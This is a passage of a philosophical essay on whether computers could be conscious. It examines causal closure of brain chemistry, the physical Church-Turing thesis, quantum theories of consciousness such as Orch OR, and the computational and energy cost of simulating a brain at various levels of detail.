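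### What Bishop and Nasuto would put in its place

Bishop and Nasuto say that a system is conscious only if it physically is the process that constitutes consciousness, whatever it computes. In the same way, a storm is a storm because it consists of the relevant physical processes, such as pressure differences and moving moisture. A simulation of a storm consists of voltages in silicon, so it is a different process, however accurate it is.

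Long division is a problem for this test too. Searle working on paper is physically very different from a computer, but both seem to be dividing. The test gives the right result for storms because we already know that a storm's physical make-up matters. To apply it to minds, Bishop and Nasuto need an independent reason to think that minds are like storms in this respect.

They find one in metabolism, and call their position metabolic physicalism. Like Seth, they appeal to autopoiesis, which they think gives a living system something at stake. Hunger matters to an animal because of what will happen to its body, whereas a robot's designers have to decide what counts as good or bad for it. Their most formal support comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that an organism is "closed to efficient causation": its own activity produces and maintains each of its working parts.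 (This differs from both causal closure of the physical and a closed level of description.) Bishop and Nasuto report that Rosen's student Aloisius Louie proved that a system either has this property completely or lacks it, so nobody could give it to a machine by gradually adding parts. But even if the proof is sound, it does not show that consciousness requires a system to maintain itself.

Bishop and Nasuto also cite two experiments. In one, Nasuto and colleagues connected a culture of living rat neurons to a mobile robot, so that the neurons received signals from its sensors and sent commands to its motors. The system showed no evidence of understanding or agency of its own. Bishop and Nasuto infer that living tissue is not enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. A functionalist would have predicted the same result, because a culture of neurons lacks a body and most of a brain's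 causal organisation.

In the second experiment, Rajan and colleagues studied *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism that gradually stops contracting when something touches it repeatedly. It learns this by chemically modifying receptors on its surface, through mechanisms that resemble those of animal nervous systems. Bishop and Nasuto say that this chemistry is the learning, not merely a description of it. They also allow that other molecular processes could play the same role in other organisms. If so, something other than the particular chemistry makes all of these processes learning. The obvious candidate is what the processes do, as Putnam thought.

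Bishop and Nasuto, like Lerchner and Searle, allow that artificial consciousness may be possible. Ron Chrisley argues that they should allow for more ways of achieving it, because even if computation is not sufficient for consciousness, it doesn't follow that a computer can't be conscious. In his analogy, driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, but the McLaren can still be essential to winning one. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical car wins the race, not the description "McLaren", and that physical processes would likewise be entirely responsible for a machine's consciousness. Chrisley can accept this, since a running computer is also a physical process.

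## Is the chemistry of the brain causally closed?

Searle, Seth, Lerchner and Chalmers disagree about much of the argument, but none of them thinks that a soul moves ions in the brain. Premise 1 has therefore met little opposition so far. It claims that only physical causes affect the brain and that these causes are chiefly chemical and electrical. The evidence for the first claim is good, though less direct than people often suppose. The second raises the question of whether the laws of physics determine what molecules do.

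### Three strengths of closure

Philosophers have stated closure in versions of very different strength. Kim's is the most sweeping. As Gabbani (2013) quotes it, someone who traces the causes or the effects of a physical event, however far, will never leave the physical domain. Montero (2003), in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, calls this two-way closure and separates it from two weaker theses. Strong closure is the thesis that physical effects have only physical causes. Weak closure is the thesis that every physical phenomenon with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. Three imaginary cases show how they differ:

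| | A soul moves an arm that physical causes would have left still | A soul and a brain are each sufficient to move the arm | A punch causes pain in a soul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak closure | impossible | possible | possible |
| Strong closure | impossible | impossible | possible |
| Two-way closure | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Weak closure is enough for the argument about computers. In the second case, a program that left out the soul would still predict the movement of the arm. In the third, the soul has no effect on the body, so nobody needs to include it when calculating what the body does. (Such a soul would still be a problem for premise 4, because the pain would be in the soul.)

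Some events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, seem to have no sufficient cause, so Montero requires a sufficient physical cause only for events that have a sufficient cause of some kind. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, extends the thesis to the other events by saying that earlier physical circumstances fix their probabilities. He also requires the physical cause to be immediate. Otherwise a nerve impulse could act on a soul, and the soul on a muscle, and the impulse would still count as a sufficient physical cause of the movement. An earlier formulation of his, which Gabbani also quotes, adds that physical events determine later ones "according to physical laws". Weak closure doesn't include this clause, but premise 2 depends on something like it, since a program can calculate only what follows a rule.

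The word "physical" also needs a definition, and Carl Hempel pointed out a dilemma in choosing one. If "physical" means whatever today's physics includes, closure is probably false, because physicists will discover new things. If it means whatever an ideal future physics would include, nobody knows what the thesis amounts to. Montero adds that future physicists might accept Eugene Wigner's hypothesis that acts of consciousness are needed to explain the collapse of the quantum wave function. Physics could then be complete even if dualists were right that minds are among the basic ingredients of the world. She therefore takes "physical" to mean "not fundamentally mental". Papineau suggests "neither essentially mental nor biological", and offers two narrower definitions: things of the same general kind as physicists recognise now, or things at the microscopic scale. The choice between these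 two matters for molecules.

### What conservation laws and physiology show

Vicente (2006) remarks in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics* that closure is not a law that appears in physics textbooks. Physicists have not always believed it, either. Descartes held that the world conserves its total "amount of motion", the sum of every body's mass times its speed, regardless of direction. A mind could then turn a particle in the brain from north to east without changing the total. Leibniz replaced this law with the conservation of kinetic energy and of momentum, which does depend on direction. The turn would then violate the conservation of momentum unless something else took up the difference. In Leibniz's physics, where bodies affect one another only by colliding, earlier physical quantities fixed all later ones. He accepted closure but could not believe that the mind was physical, so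 he concluded that the mind has no effect on the body and that God has arranged for the two to stay coordinated.

Newton's physics reopened the question because it allowed forces that act without collisions, such as gravity, and set no limit on how many kinds there were. His followers added magnetic, chemical, vital and mental forces. By the middle of the nineteenth century physicists had concluded that all forces conserve the sum of kinetic and potential energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) explains why this discovery did not rule out the soul, although people sometimes say it did. A mental force could store energy and release it later, just as a ball thrown upwards loses kinetic energy as it rises and regains it as it falls. Many Victorians believed in "nervous energy" of this kind. Conservation excluded only forces that arise spontaneously, because without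 a strict law nothing would ensure that they returned the energy they took.

Conservation laws may prove even less than this. Gibb argues in *Causal Closure Principles and the Laws of Conservation of Energy and Momentum* that they do not establish closure even if no non-physical energy exists. One would also have to assume, among other things, that a non-physical thing could affect a physical system only through its energy or momentum. Energy conservation also depends on the laws of nature staying the same over time. A mind that altered those laws inside a skull would suspend conservation there, and anyone who believes in such a mind can accept every measurement made elsewhere.

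The main evidence therefore comes from physiology. During the twentieth century, biologists learned in detail how nerve cells fire, what DNA does and which reactions take place inside cells, and they never needed a force that acts only inside living bodies to explain what they found. According to Vicente, whenever a non-physical cause seemed to be at work, scientists found either that the cause was physical after all or that something else physical was responsible.

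Montero doubts that this is enough. She has never seen a cat in the alley behind her home, but she walks there only by day, so she has no evidence that the alley is free of cats at night. Physiologists who investigate only the bodily causes of movement might miss a mental cause for the same reason. An opponent of physicalism might add that everyone finds mental causes by introspection.

The comparison is too favourable to the mental cause. A cat that knocked over the dustbins every night would leave visible signs by morning. Similarly, a mental force that moved ions would leave them where the known forces would not have put them. Physiologists do look for discrepancies between what their models predict and what cells do, and they have found none that require a new force to explain them. This is evidence against such a force, but it is only as precise as their measurements. They have studied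 single cells and small pieces of tissue far more exactly than the brain of someone making a decision.

### From the laws of physics to molecules

Chemistry is not causally closed. In a brain, for example, a radioactive potassium atom may turn into calcium, which is a nuclear event with chemical effects. Papineau observes that biology isn't closed either, since a meteorite can kill off the dinosaurs. Nuclear events in the brain are rare compared with ordinary reactions, and they are physical, so a programmer could treat them as inputs. It matters more whether the laws of physics, together with the physical circumstances, determine the ordinary reactions.

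In 1929, a few years after the discovery of quantum mechanics, Paul Dirac wrote that physicists completely knew the laws behind "the whole of chemistry", and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. The physicist Sean Carroll argues more broadly in "Consciousness and the Laws of Physics" (2021) that physicists know the laws governing the particles and forces of everyday life, including those in people, and that anyone who thinks consciousness affects these particles must say how the equations should change. Unknown forces may exist, but experiments on electrons and nuclei should already have revealed any that affect them strongly enough to matter in a brain. This argument is useful because it doesn't require measurements inside a brain. However, it assumes that particles behave in brains as they do elsewhere, which a determined dualist would deny.

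The philosopher Robin Hendry, in *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry*, disputes Dirac's claim without appealing to anything mental. To apply quantum mechanics to an isolated molecule, one writes down its Hamiltonian, the expression for its total energy:

H = −Σᵢ (ħ²/2mᵢ)∇ᵢ² + Σᵢ<ⱼ qᵢqⱼ/(4πε₀rᵢⱼ)

The first sum is the energy of motion of all the electrons and nuclei, where m is a particle's mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The second is the electrical energy of every pair of particles, with charges qᵢ and qⱼ at a distance rᵢⱼ. To write this expression for a molecule, one needs to know only which particles it contains, not how they are connected. Ethanol (CH₃CH₂OH) and dimethyl ether (CH₃OCH₃) contain the same particles: two carbon nuclei, six hydrogen nuclei, one oxygen nucleus and 26 electrons. They therefore have the same Hamiltonian, although ethanol is the alcohol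 in wine and dimethyl ether is a gas at room temperature.

Chemists can still calculate the properties of ethanol, using what they call the Born-Oppenheimer approximation:

1. Nuclei are much heavier than electrons and move more slowly, so the chemist treats the two kinds of motion separately.
2. The chemist holds the nuclei still, in positions near those that experiments have found in ethanol, and calculates the energy of the electrons around them.
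3. The chemist repeats this for slightly different positions and finds that the energy is lowest at the arrangement that ethanol actually has.

This explains why ethanol is stable, but the chemist put in ethanol's structure at the second step. Someone who started from the structure of dimethyl ether would find another low point in the energy there. Hendry raises a similar problem about symmetry. The electrical force has no preferred direction, so the solutions of the full equation should in general be spherically symmetrical. Yet a hydrogen chloride molecule has a positive end and a negative end.

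Hendry suggests that molecular structure may be strongly emergent. By this he means that the quantum laws hold without exception but leave several outcomes open, and that the molecule's structure, a property of the whole, determines which one occurs. He claims only that the evidence supports this view at least as well as it supports the view that physics fixes everything in chemistry.

### Ethanol and Schrödinger's cat

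Franklin and Seifert, in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*, reply that Hendry's puzzle is not specific to chemistry. One way to understand the lowest-energy solution of the full equation is as a superposition of all the structures that the particles could form, in which none of them is definite. Schrödinger's cat, neither definitely alive nor definitely dead, is in the same condition. Following Tim Maudlin, they describe the general problem as a conflict between three claims:

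- The wave function, the mathematical description that quantum mechanics gives of a system, is complete.
- It always changes in accordance with a linear equation such as Schrödinger's, under which superpositions persist.
- Measurements have definite outcomes.

These cannot all be true, so every interpretation of quantum mechanics must reject one of them. Franklin and Seifert argue that whichever solution is correct will also explain why chemists find definite structures. On the many-worlds interpretation, for instance, the superposition remains, but its parts soon stop interfering with one another, and each part contains a molecule with one structure. On the de Broglie-Bohm theory, the particles always have definite positions. On both accounts, a completely isolated molecule may lack the structure that chemists ascribe to it.

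Fortin and Lombardi (2021), in *Is the problem of molecular structure just the quantum measurement problem?*, call the reply too optimistic, because they think solving the measurement problem is relevant to molecular structure but does not fully account for it. *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* rejects emergence for a different reason, holding that decoherence makes it redundant. Decoherence is the process by which a system loses the interference between the parts of a superposition, usually through contact with its surroundings. Franklin and Seifert doubt that decoherence can make emergence redundant without an interpretation of quantum mechanics.

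For the argument about computers, the dispute matters less than it seems to. The molecules in a brain constantly collide with water, so they are not isolated. Franklin and Seifert give decoherence times for molecules of the order of femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second. They also note that a molecule is usually so unlikely to turn spontaneously into a different isomer (a molecule with the same atoms connected differently) that it keeps its structure indefinitely. A simulation of a drinker's brain would start with ethanol in it, just as it would have to start with neurons in particular places. Hendry could object that the structure might go on affecting the particles in ways that the equation does not determine, but those effects would be very regular. He quotes the chemist Nevil Sidgwick, who observed in 1936 that among hundreds of thousands of substances there were "never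 more isomeric forms than the theory permits". A programmer could therefore add the rules of structural chemistry to those of quantum mechanics.

Whether Hendry's view contradicts premise 1 depends on the definition of "physical". Molecular structure is neither mental nor biological, so on Papineau's broadest definition it is a physical cause. Closure would fail only on the narrowest definition, under which it requires every microscopic event to have sufficient microscopic causes.

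### Whether closure needs several levels

George Ellis, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town, thinks that causal closure fails at the microscopic level. In *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020), he arranges nature in nine levels, from particle physics through molecules, cells and individuals up to society and the natural environment. Each level has a reliable relation between starting conditions and outcomes, which he calls an effective theory. But the outcomes also depend on constraints from other levels, so no level is complete by itself. He concludes that in engineering and biology, the levels are causally closed only when taken together.

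Digital computers are one of his examples. The same chip can sort names or add up prices, and its electrons move differently in each case because the algorithm is different. Living things are another example, because their constraints change with time. When an animal keeps its temperature steady, for instance, a goal of the whole animal affects which reactions speed up in its cells.

The obvious reply to Ellis is that an algorithm in a running computer consists of electric charges in its memory, so a physicist who knew the position of every charge would already have included the algorithm in their description, whether or not they recognised it as one. The same goes for the molecules by which an animal regulates its temperature. Ellis answers by appealing to symmetry. The basic laws are the same in all places and directions, but a crystal's structure is not, so he argues that nobody could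 derive the crystal's properties from those laws in a strictly bottom-up way, even in principle.

This is a good point about laws, but premise 1 is about causes. The laws of mechanics are the same in all horizontal directions, yet a draught or a slight tilt makes a pencil balanced on its point fall in one of them. The physical causes of an event include how the matter was arranged beforehand, and that arrangement can be less symmetrical than the laws. A simulation that included every charge and molecule in the brain would already include what Ellis calls the higher levels. Ellis's claim is a more serious problem for someone who wants to simulate only one level, as McLean's "practical" functionalist does.

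Nancy Cartwright's doubt is more radical. According to Vicente, she holds that the laws of physics describe highly controlled settings and that we have no reason to think they apply anywhere else. For example, Newtonian physics cannot predict where a dollar bill dropped from a window onto an open street will land. Cartwright considers it dogmatic to assume, as most people do, that the bill obeys Newton's laws anyway and the breeze is just too complicated to calculate. Her doubt would also apply to a living brain, which is much more like the street than like a laboratory apparatus.

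One reply to Cartwright is that there are many cases between the laboratory and the street. An experimenter could drop the bill in a vacuum, then in still air, then in a wind tunnel with one steady current, then with several. As currents are added, the predictions get gradually worse, as one would expect if the laws still held and the experimenter knew less and less about the air. This doesn't prove that the laws hold in the street, because one still has to extrapolate from the last case tested. But even if Cartwright is right, she gives no reason to believe in souls. Whatever pushes the bill about is neither mental nor biological, so closure in the broad sense could still be true. Premise 2 would be harder to defend, because a programmer couldn't calculate the bill's path if no law covered it.

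### What an interactionist would have to find

Interactionist dualists, such as Eccles, believe that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. They need not deny anything that physiologists have found. Montero describes how they can accept that every movement has bodily causes but add that these are not the only causes. On this view, physiologists can be right about the causes they report, as long as they don't claim that there are no others.

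Quantum mechanics allows some events that nothing determines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these events still leave no room for the mind to act as dualists propose if physical circumstances fix their chances. To make any difference, the mind would have to alter those chances, and closure would then be false.

A change in how often a nerve ending releases its chemical transmitter would support interactionism if nothing physical explained the change. Suppose physical circumstances give a certain nerve ending a 30 per cent chance of releasing its transmitter when an impulse arrives. If the rate rose to 35 per cent whenever the person decided to move, with every physical circumstance unchanged, closure would be false. In 1,000 trials, the typical random error in the measured rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the increase would be noticeable.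 But keeping the physical circumstances unchanged would be hard, because much of the brain changes when a person makes a decision, and an ordinary chemical signal could explain the higher rate.

A mind could also act without changing how often any single nerve ending releases transmitter. If two endings each release it in 30 per cent of trials, independently of each other, both will do so in 9 per cent. A mind that made them act in unison could raise this to 30 per cent without changing either ending's own rate. This too would violate closure if the physical circumstances fixed the chance of joint release at 9 per cent. An experimenter would therefore have to look for unexplained coordination as well as unexplained changes in rate. Physiologists have found no sign of either, though nobody has been able to fix the physical state of a whole working brain and observe the person making a decision.

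Some dualists would expect the experimenter to find no violation of closure. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* argues that several forms of naturalistic dualism, on which the mind emerges from the body, are consistent with the strongest closure principles that anyone can plausibly defend. If so, even perfect evidence for closure would not refute these forms of dualism. But such evidence would mean that a calculation from physical causes alone could predict what the body does, and the argument about computers needs only this from premise 1.

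### Whether the argument needs closure at all

A programmer could include a soul's workings in the program if they were computable. The Victorians' nervous energy might have been computable, because it would have obeyed a strict law. The program could also include a mind that acted partly at random, as long as its probabilities were fixed, by drawing random numbers with the same probabilities. It would then produce one of the courses that the person's life might have taken, though not necessarily the actual one. The brain's behaviour would be impossible for a computer to simulate only if the mind's interventions followed no computable rule, not even a statistical one.

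A dualist could still object that the program reproduces only what the mind does to the brain, and that the experience was in the mind. But this is an objection to premise 3 or 4, and it would be just as strong if the mind were made of atoms.

Closure is useful mainly as evidence that whatever moves the brain follows computable rules, because the known physical forces are few and physicists have equations for them. But closure does not guarantee that the rules are computable. In an imaginary world containing only a clock and a particle, the particle's movements could depend on a numbered list of all the computer programs that take no input. At the clock's first tick, the particle moves left if program 1 would eventually stop and right if it would run for ever. At the second tick it does the same for program 2, and so on. Every movement has a sufficient physical cause, since the reading on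 the clock fixes it by a strict law. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, so no computer could predict all the particle's movements.

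## Can that chemistry be computed, and at what cost?

A world like the one with the clock and the particle is logically possible, so premise 2 needs evidence about the laws of our own world. People often support it instead with a thesis from the 1930s that addresses a different question.

### The mathematical thesis and the physical one

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact definition of what a person can work out by following a fixed method with pencil and paper. In Turing's version, a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can carry out every such method. This is the Church-Turing thesis. It concerns methods of calculation and leaves open whether any method can track a protein's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that recent philosophers of mind often misunderstand it, and *Philosophical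 Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* notes that people often conflate it with a different thesis about physical systems.

Deutsch (1985) made the physical thesis precise in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. He proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. The simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system, even statistically. The computer works by finite means if only a finite part of it moves at each step, the motion depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the motion can be written down in full.

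An ordinary computer cannot meet this standard in classical physics. A classical particle can be at any point on a continuous line, and there are more such points than possible inputs to a Turing machine, so the machine can only produce closer and closer approximations. Deutsch argued that a universal quantum computer could meet the standard for real systems, given what was then known about the forces in nature. Premise 2 requires less. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) describes a weaker version, on which a computer can approximate any physical process as accurately as a particular case demands. Below, "physical Church-Turing thesis" means this weaker version. It would be too weak for premise 2 only if cognition depended on infinitely precise quantities, which Chalmers lists among the discoveries that would count against him.

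Deutsch treats his principle as an empirical claim, like the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute it, but a well-tested theory might contradict it. He sees nothing paradoxical in a device that reports, within a fixed time, whether any given program will ever stop. Experimenters could test a theory that predicted such a device by running the programs on an ordinary computer. If a program stopped after the device had reported that it never would, the theory would be false.

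No well-tested theory predicts such a device, and physicists routinely solve the known equations for ordinary matter numerically. This is good evidence for premise 2, but only to the extent that those equations describe what happens in a brain.

### Penrose's denial

Penrose's reason for thinking that they leave something out comes from mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argues roughly as follows:

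1. Suppose that a mathematician recognises mathematical truths by running some program.
2. The program amounts to a set of formal rules, so Gödel's method yields a statement G that it cannot prove if the rules are consistent.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the program cannot, which contradicts the first step.

The third step is the weak one. Gödel's method shows that G is true if the rules are consistent, and a program can prove that too. To show that G is true without that condition, the mathematician would have to know that the program in their own head never contradicts itself. Mathematicians make mistakes, and nobody could check a program of that size by reading it.

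If Penrose were right, the brain would need a physical process that no algorithm can track. Together with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff he proposed one, in a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. It concerns microtubules, hollow protein cylinders about 24 nanometres across that help cells keep their shape. Their building blocks are molecules of a protein called tubulin, which can take more than one shape. According to the theory, many tubulins enter a superposition of shapes together. Two arrangements of mass bend space-time differently, and Penrose supposes that nature cannot sustain both for long. The superposition collapses by itself after a time of about

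τ ≈ ħ/E

where E is a gravitational energy that measures how much the two arrangements differ. For 10⁹ tubulins the time comes to about half a second. Penrose holds that these collapses are not computable and that they are the events of which consciousness consists.

Nobody has observed a collapse caused by gravity. According to a 2025 survey, *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, an experiment has refuted a related model by Lajos Diósi, which predicted that collapsing systems would emit radiation. Penrose's model predicts no radiation, so the experiment does not refute it.

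### How long a superposition could last in a neuron

Orch OR works only if gravity ends the superposition before the surroundings do. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly the surroundings would act, starting with whole neurons. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would have each of those ions both inside and outside. A single collision with a water molecule is enough to reveal where an ion is. With a million ions, the superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Even in an imaginary neuron that needed only one ion to fire, it would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

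For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink in the electrical polarisation that travels along the tube, and asked how long the kink could be in two places at once. His formula is

τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s)

where a is the distance to the nearest ion outside, m the ion's mass, T the temperature, N the number of charges in the kink, q the charge of an electron, s the distance between the two places, and k and g are Boltzmann's and Coulomb's constants. With N at about 1,000 and s at about 24 nanometres, τ is about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought, speech and the firing of neurons take between a thousandth of a second and a second or so, at least ten billion times longer.

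Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accept the result for whole neurons but say that Orch OR never involved travelling kinks. In their model, the two superposed shapes of a tubulin differ by about the width of an atomic nucleus, which makes s about ten million times smaller and τ correspondingly longer. They also replace Tegmark's charges with the weaker electrical effect of a molecule with a positive and a negative end. They object that, under his formula, superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, which is the opposite of what experimenters observe.

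Later calculations disagree about how long quantum coherence lasts in microtubules. Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, treat the inside of a microtubule as a cavity that traps electromagnetic waves and protects entangled states. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) cites a much shorter coherence time and notes that it agrees with estimates for photosynthesis.

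| Source | What keeps the state coherent | Lifetime in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* | no special protection | 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ |
| Tegmark | no special protection | 10⁻¹³ |
| Mavromatos and colleagues | the tube acts as a cavity | 10⁻⁶ |
| Hagan and colleagues | smaller separation, weaker electrical effects | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues | also ordered water and a surrounding gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

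Even after Hagan and colleagues correct Tegmark's formula, the superposition's lifetime is too short for the half-second collapse and for most neural processes. It approaches these timescales only if the cell's water forms an ordered layer around the microtubules, which metabolic energy and a gel of another protein, actin, help to maintain.

New Scientist (2024) reported experiments in which energy from light spread about five times further along microtubules than classical calculations predicted, and two anaesthetics shortened the distance slightly. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the distances as 6.6 nanometres without an anaesthetic, 5.6 with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. But the microtubules were in test tubes, and all three distances are shorter than one tubulin pair.

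Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, injected rats with a drug that stabilises microtubules and then gave them isoflurane. The rats took on average 69 seconds longer than before to stop righting themselves when placed on their backs, according to *Conscious active inference II*, a review from the same laboratory. *Quantum theories of consciousness* reports that another group broadly replicated the effect with different microtubule drugs. These results suggest that microtubules have something to do with anaesthesia, but they don't show that the connection is quantum. Neurons also use microtubules as tracks for carrying supplies, and a drug that stiffens the tracks could change a neuron's sensitivity by ordinary chemistry.

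Wiest (2025) reads the evidence more generously in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, and adds that there is direct evidence of a large entangled state in the living human brain. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds that no experiment has demonstrated quantum processing by microtubules in a living organism, and that long-lived coherence at body temperature still lacks empirical support. The second assessment fits the microtubule experiments better.

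Premise 2 could still be true even if microtubules are quantum computers, because Deutsch showed that a quantum computer calculates exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. It may do so much faster, so a quantum brain might take far more computation to simulate on an ordinary computer, but the simulation would still be possible. Penrose therefore needs the further claim that gravitational collapse follows no computable rule. The experiments with anaesthetics don't test this claim. If collapses were simply random, with fixed probabilities, they would not prevent a simulation.

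### Why chemists approximate

Tegmark's result, if it holds, helps anyone who wants to simulate a brain, because simulating quantum mechanics is practical only when most of the entanglement doesn't matter.

To describe one particle exactly, a program must store a number, called an amplitude, for every place where the particle could be. A coarse grid with ten points in each direction has 1,000 places. For two particles the program needs an amplitude for every pair of places, which makes a million, and for n particles it needs 10³ⁿ. Even this crude grid requires 10¹⁰⁵ numbers for the 35 nuclei and electrons of ethanol, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Adding a single water molecule multiplies the total by another 10³⁹. The program can't avoid this by treating each particle separately, because entanglement makes the amplitudes for one depend on where the others are.

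The Born-Oppenheimer approximation holds the nuclei still, which removes 9 of ethanol's 35 particles from the calculation. Density functional theory simplifies the problem much further by replacing the joint description of all the electrons with their density, a single number for each point in space, however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density of a system in its lowest-energy state determines all its other properties. Nobody knows the exact formula for calculating the energy from the density, so chemists use approximate ones. In standard versions, the computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes about eight times as long.

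Molecular dynamics takes even less computation because it leaves out the electrons. It treats atoms as charged balls joined by springs and moves them according to Newton's laws. In the usual versions the springs cannot break, so these programs can simulate protein folding but not chemical reactions. To simulate an enzyme, chemists apply quantum methods to the few dozen atoms where the reaction happens and molecular dynamics to the rest.

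These methods weaken premise 2 slightly. The exact equations would give any accuracy required, but they take too much computation to solve for a cell, and more computing power alone doesn't eliminate the errors of the practical methods. At body temperature, an error of 6 kilojoules per mole in the energy barrier to a reaction changes its predicted rate tenfold, and common versions of density functional theory often err by that much. A modeller can instead measure the rate and put it into the program. The program then reproduces the chemistry without deriving it from physics, which is enough for premise 2 as long as the measurements cover every condition that arises in the brain.

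### The cost of one simulated second

The cost of following every atom in a brain with molecular dynamics is easy to estimate roughly:

1. A brain has a mass of about 1.4 kilograms and is mostly water. Eighteen grams of water contain 6 × 10²³ molecules of three atoms each, so the brain has about 10²⁶ atoms.
2. The fastest vibrations, those of hydrogen atoms, take about ten femtoseconds. To follow them the program must recalculate every position about once a femtosecond, or 10¹⁵ times per simulated second.
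3. Each atom has a few hundred neighbours within a nanometre, and the force from each takes some tens of arithmetical operations. That makes about 10⁴ operations per atom per step.

One simulated second therefore takes 10²⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 10⁴ = 10⁴⁵ operations. The fastest supercomputers in the public rankings perform a little over 10¹⁸ operations a second. One of them would need about 10²⁷ seconds, or 3 × 10¹⁹ years, about two billion times the age of the universe. Longer time steps and more efficient code might reduce the number of operations by a factor of a hundred, but quantum methods for the reactions would increase it.

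Energy is an even firmer limit than time. At 10¹¹ operations per joule, slightly better than the most efficient supercomputers, the simulated second would use 10³⁴ joules, about as much as the Sun gives out in ten months. Engineers will improve on that efficiency, but Landauer's principle sets a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased. Even if every operation erased only one bit, a simulation that ran as fast as a living brain would need nearly 1 per cent of the Sun's output. A computer that erased nothing could in theory use less, but nobody has built one on a useful scale.

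Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made a series of estimates in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a study of what it would take to copy a particular brain into software. They listed levels of detail and the operations per second that each would require in real time:

| What the program tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Which neurons fire, and when | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical currents within each neuron | 10²² |
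| Concentrations of metabolites | 10²⁵ |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Where the complexes are | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules and their random motion | 10⁴³ |

The figure of 10⁴⁵ for atoms fits just below the bottom row of the table. Tracking where every molecule is, as in the bottom row, takes ten trillion times as much computation as tracking how many molecules of each kind are in each small region, as in the row above.

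### A whole cell in a computer

Biologists have simulated one living cell at roughly the level of detail that takes less computation. The cell, JCVI-syn3A, is a bacterium about half a thousandth of a millimetre across. Researchers have cut its genome down to 493 genes, close to the fewest it needs to grow and divide normally. In *Bringing the Genetically Minimal Cell to Life on a Computer in 4D* (2026), Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues simulated its whole life cycle of about 105 minutes. The simulated cell takes in nutrients, reads its genes, makes proteins, copies its chromosome, grows and divides. Their previous three-dimensional simulations, published in 2022, covered only the first 20 minutes.

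The program divides the cell into tiny cubes. Proteins and other large molecules hop between neighbouring cubes at random and react when they meet. Differential equations describe the small molecules of metabolism, which are too numerous to follow one by one, and a separate program moves the chromosome. Each run took several days on two graphics processors. No two runs were the same, because the reactions happen at random. The simulated cells took about as long to divide as real ones and also matched them on other measurements, such as the number of ribosomes.

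This is the best direct evidence that a computer can calculate the chemistry of something alive, though it concerns reaction rates and diffusion, not atoms. Many of the rates came from experiments on real cells, and the researchers used images of real cells to constrain how the model cell grew. In *Molecular Dynamics Simulation of an Entire Cell* (2023), Jan Stevens, Siewert-Jan Marrink and colleagues assembled a more detailed model of the same bacterium from about 560 million particles, which represent more than six billion atoms. They offered it as a starting point for simulations and did not follow the cell through its life.

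A brain has about 2 × 10¹⁶ times as many atoms as this cell. If the less demanding program takes five days for a run on two processors, it is about 70 times slower than the living cell. Simulating a brain in real time would then need about 3 × 10¹⁸ processors. At 10¹³ operations a second each, they would perform 3 × 10³¹ operations a second, which is within a factor of about 30 of Sandberg and Bostrom's 10³⁰ for simulating the locations of protein complexes. The scaling is crude, because it treats a neuron as a collection of bacteria. It also ignores the missing data, which may be the harder problem. Human cells draw on some 20,000 protein-coding genes, and nobody has measured most of the reaction rates.

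### Thagard's argument from energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks that costs of this kind count against functionalism itself. Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, attacks substrate independence, the thesis that thinking does not depend on any particular kind of material:

1. Real-world information processing depends on energy.
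2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
4. So substrate independence is false.

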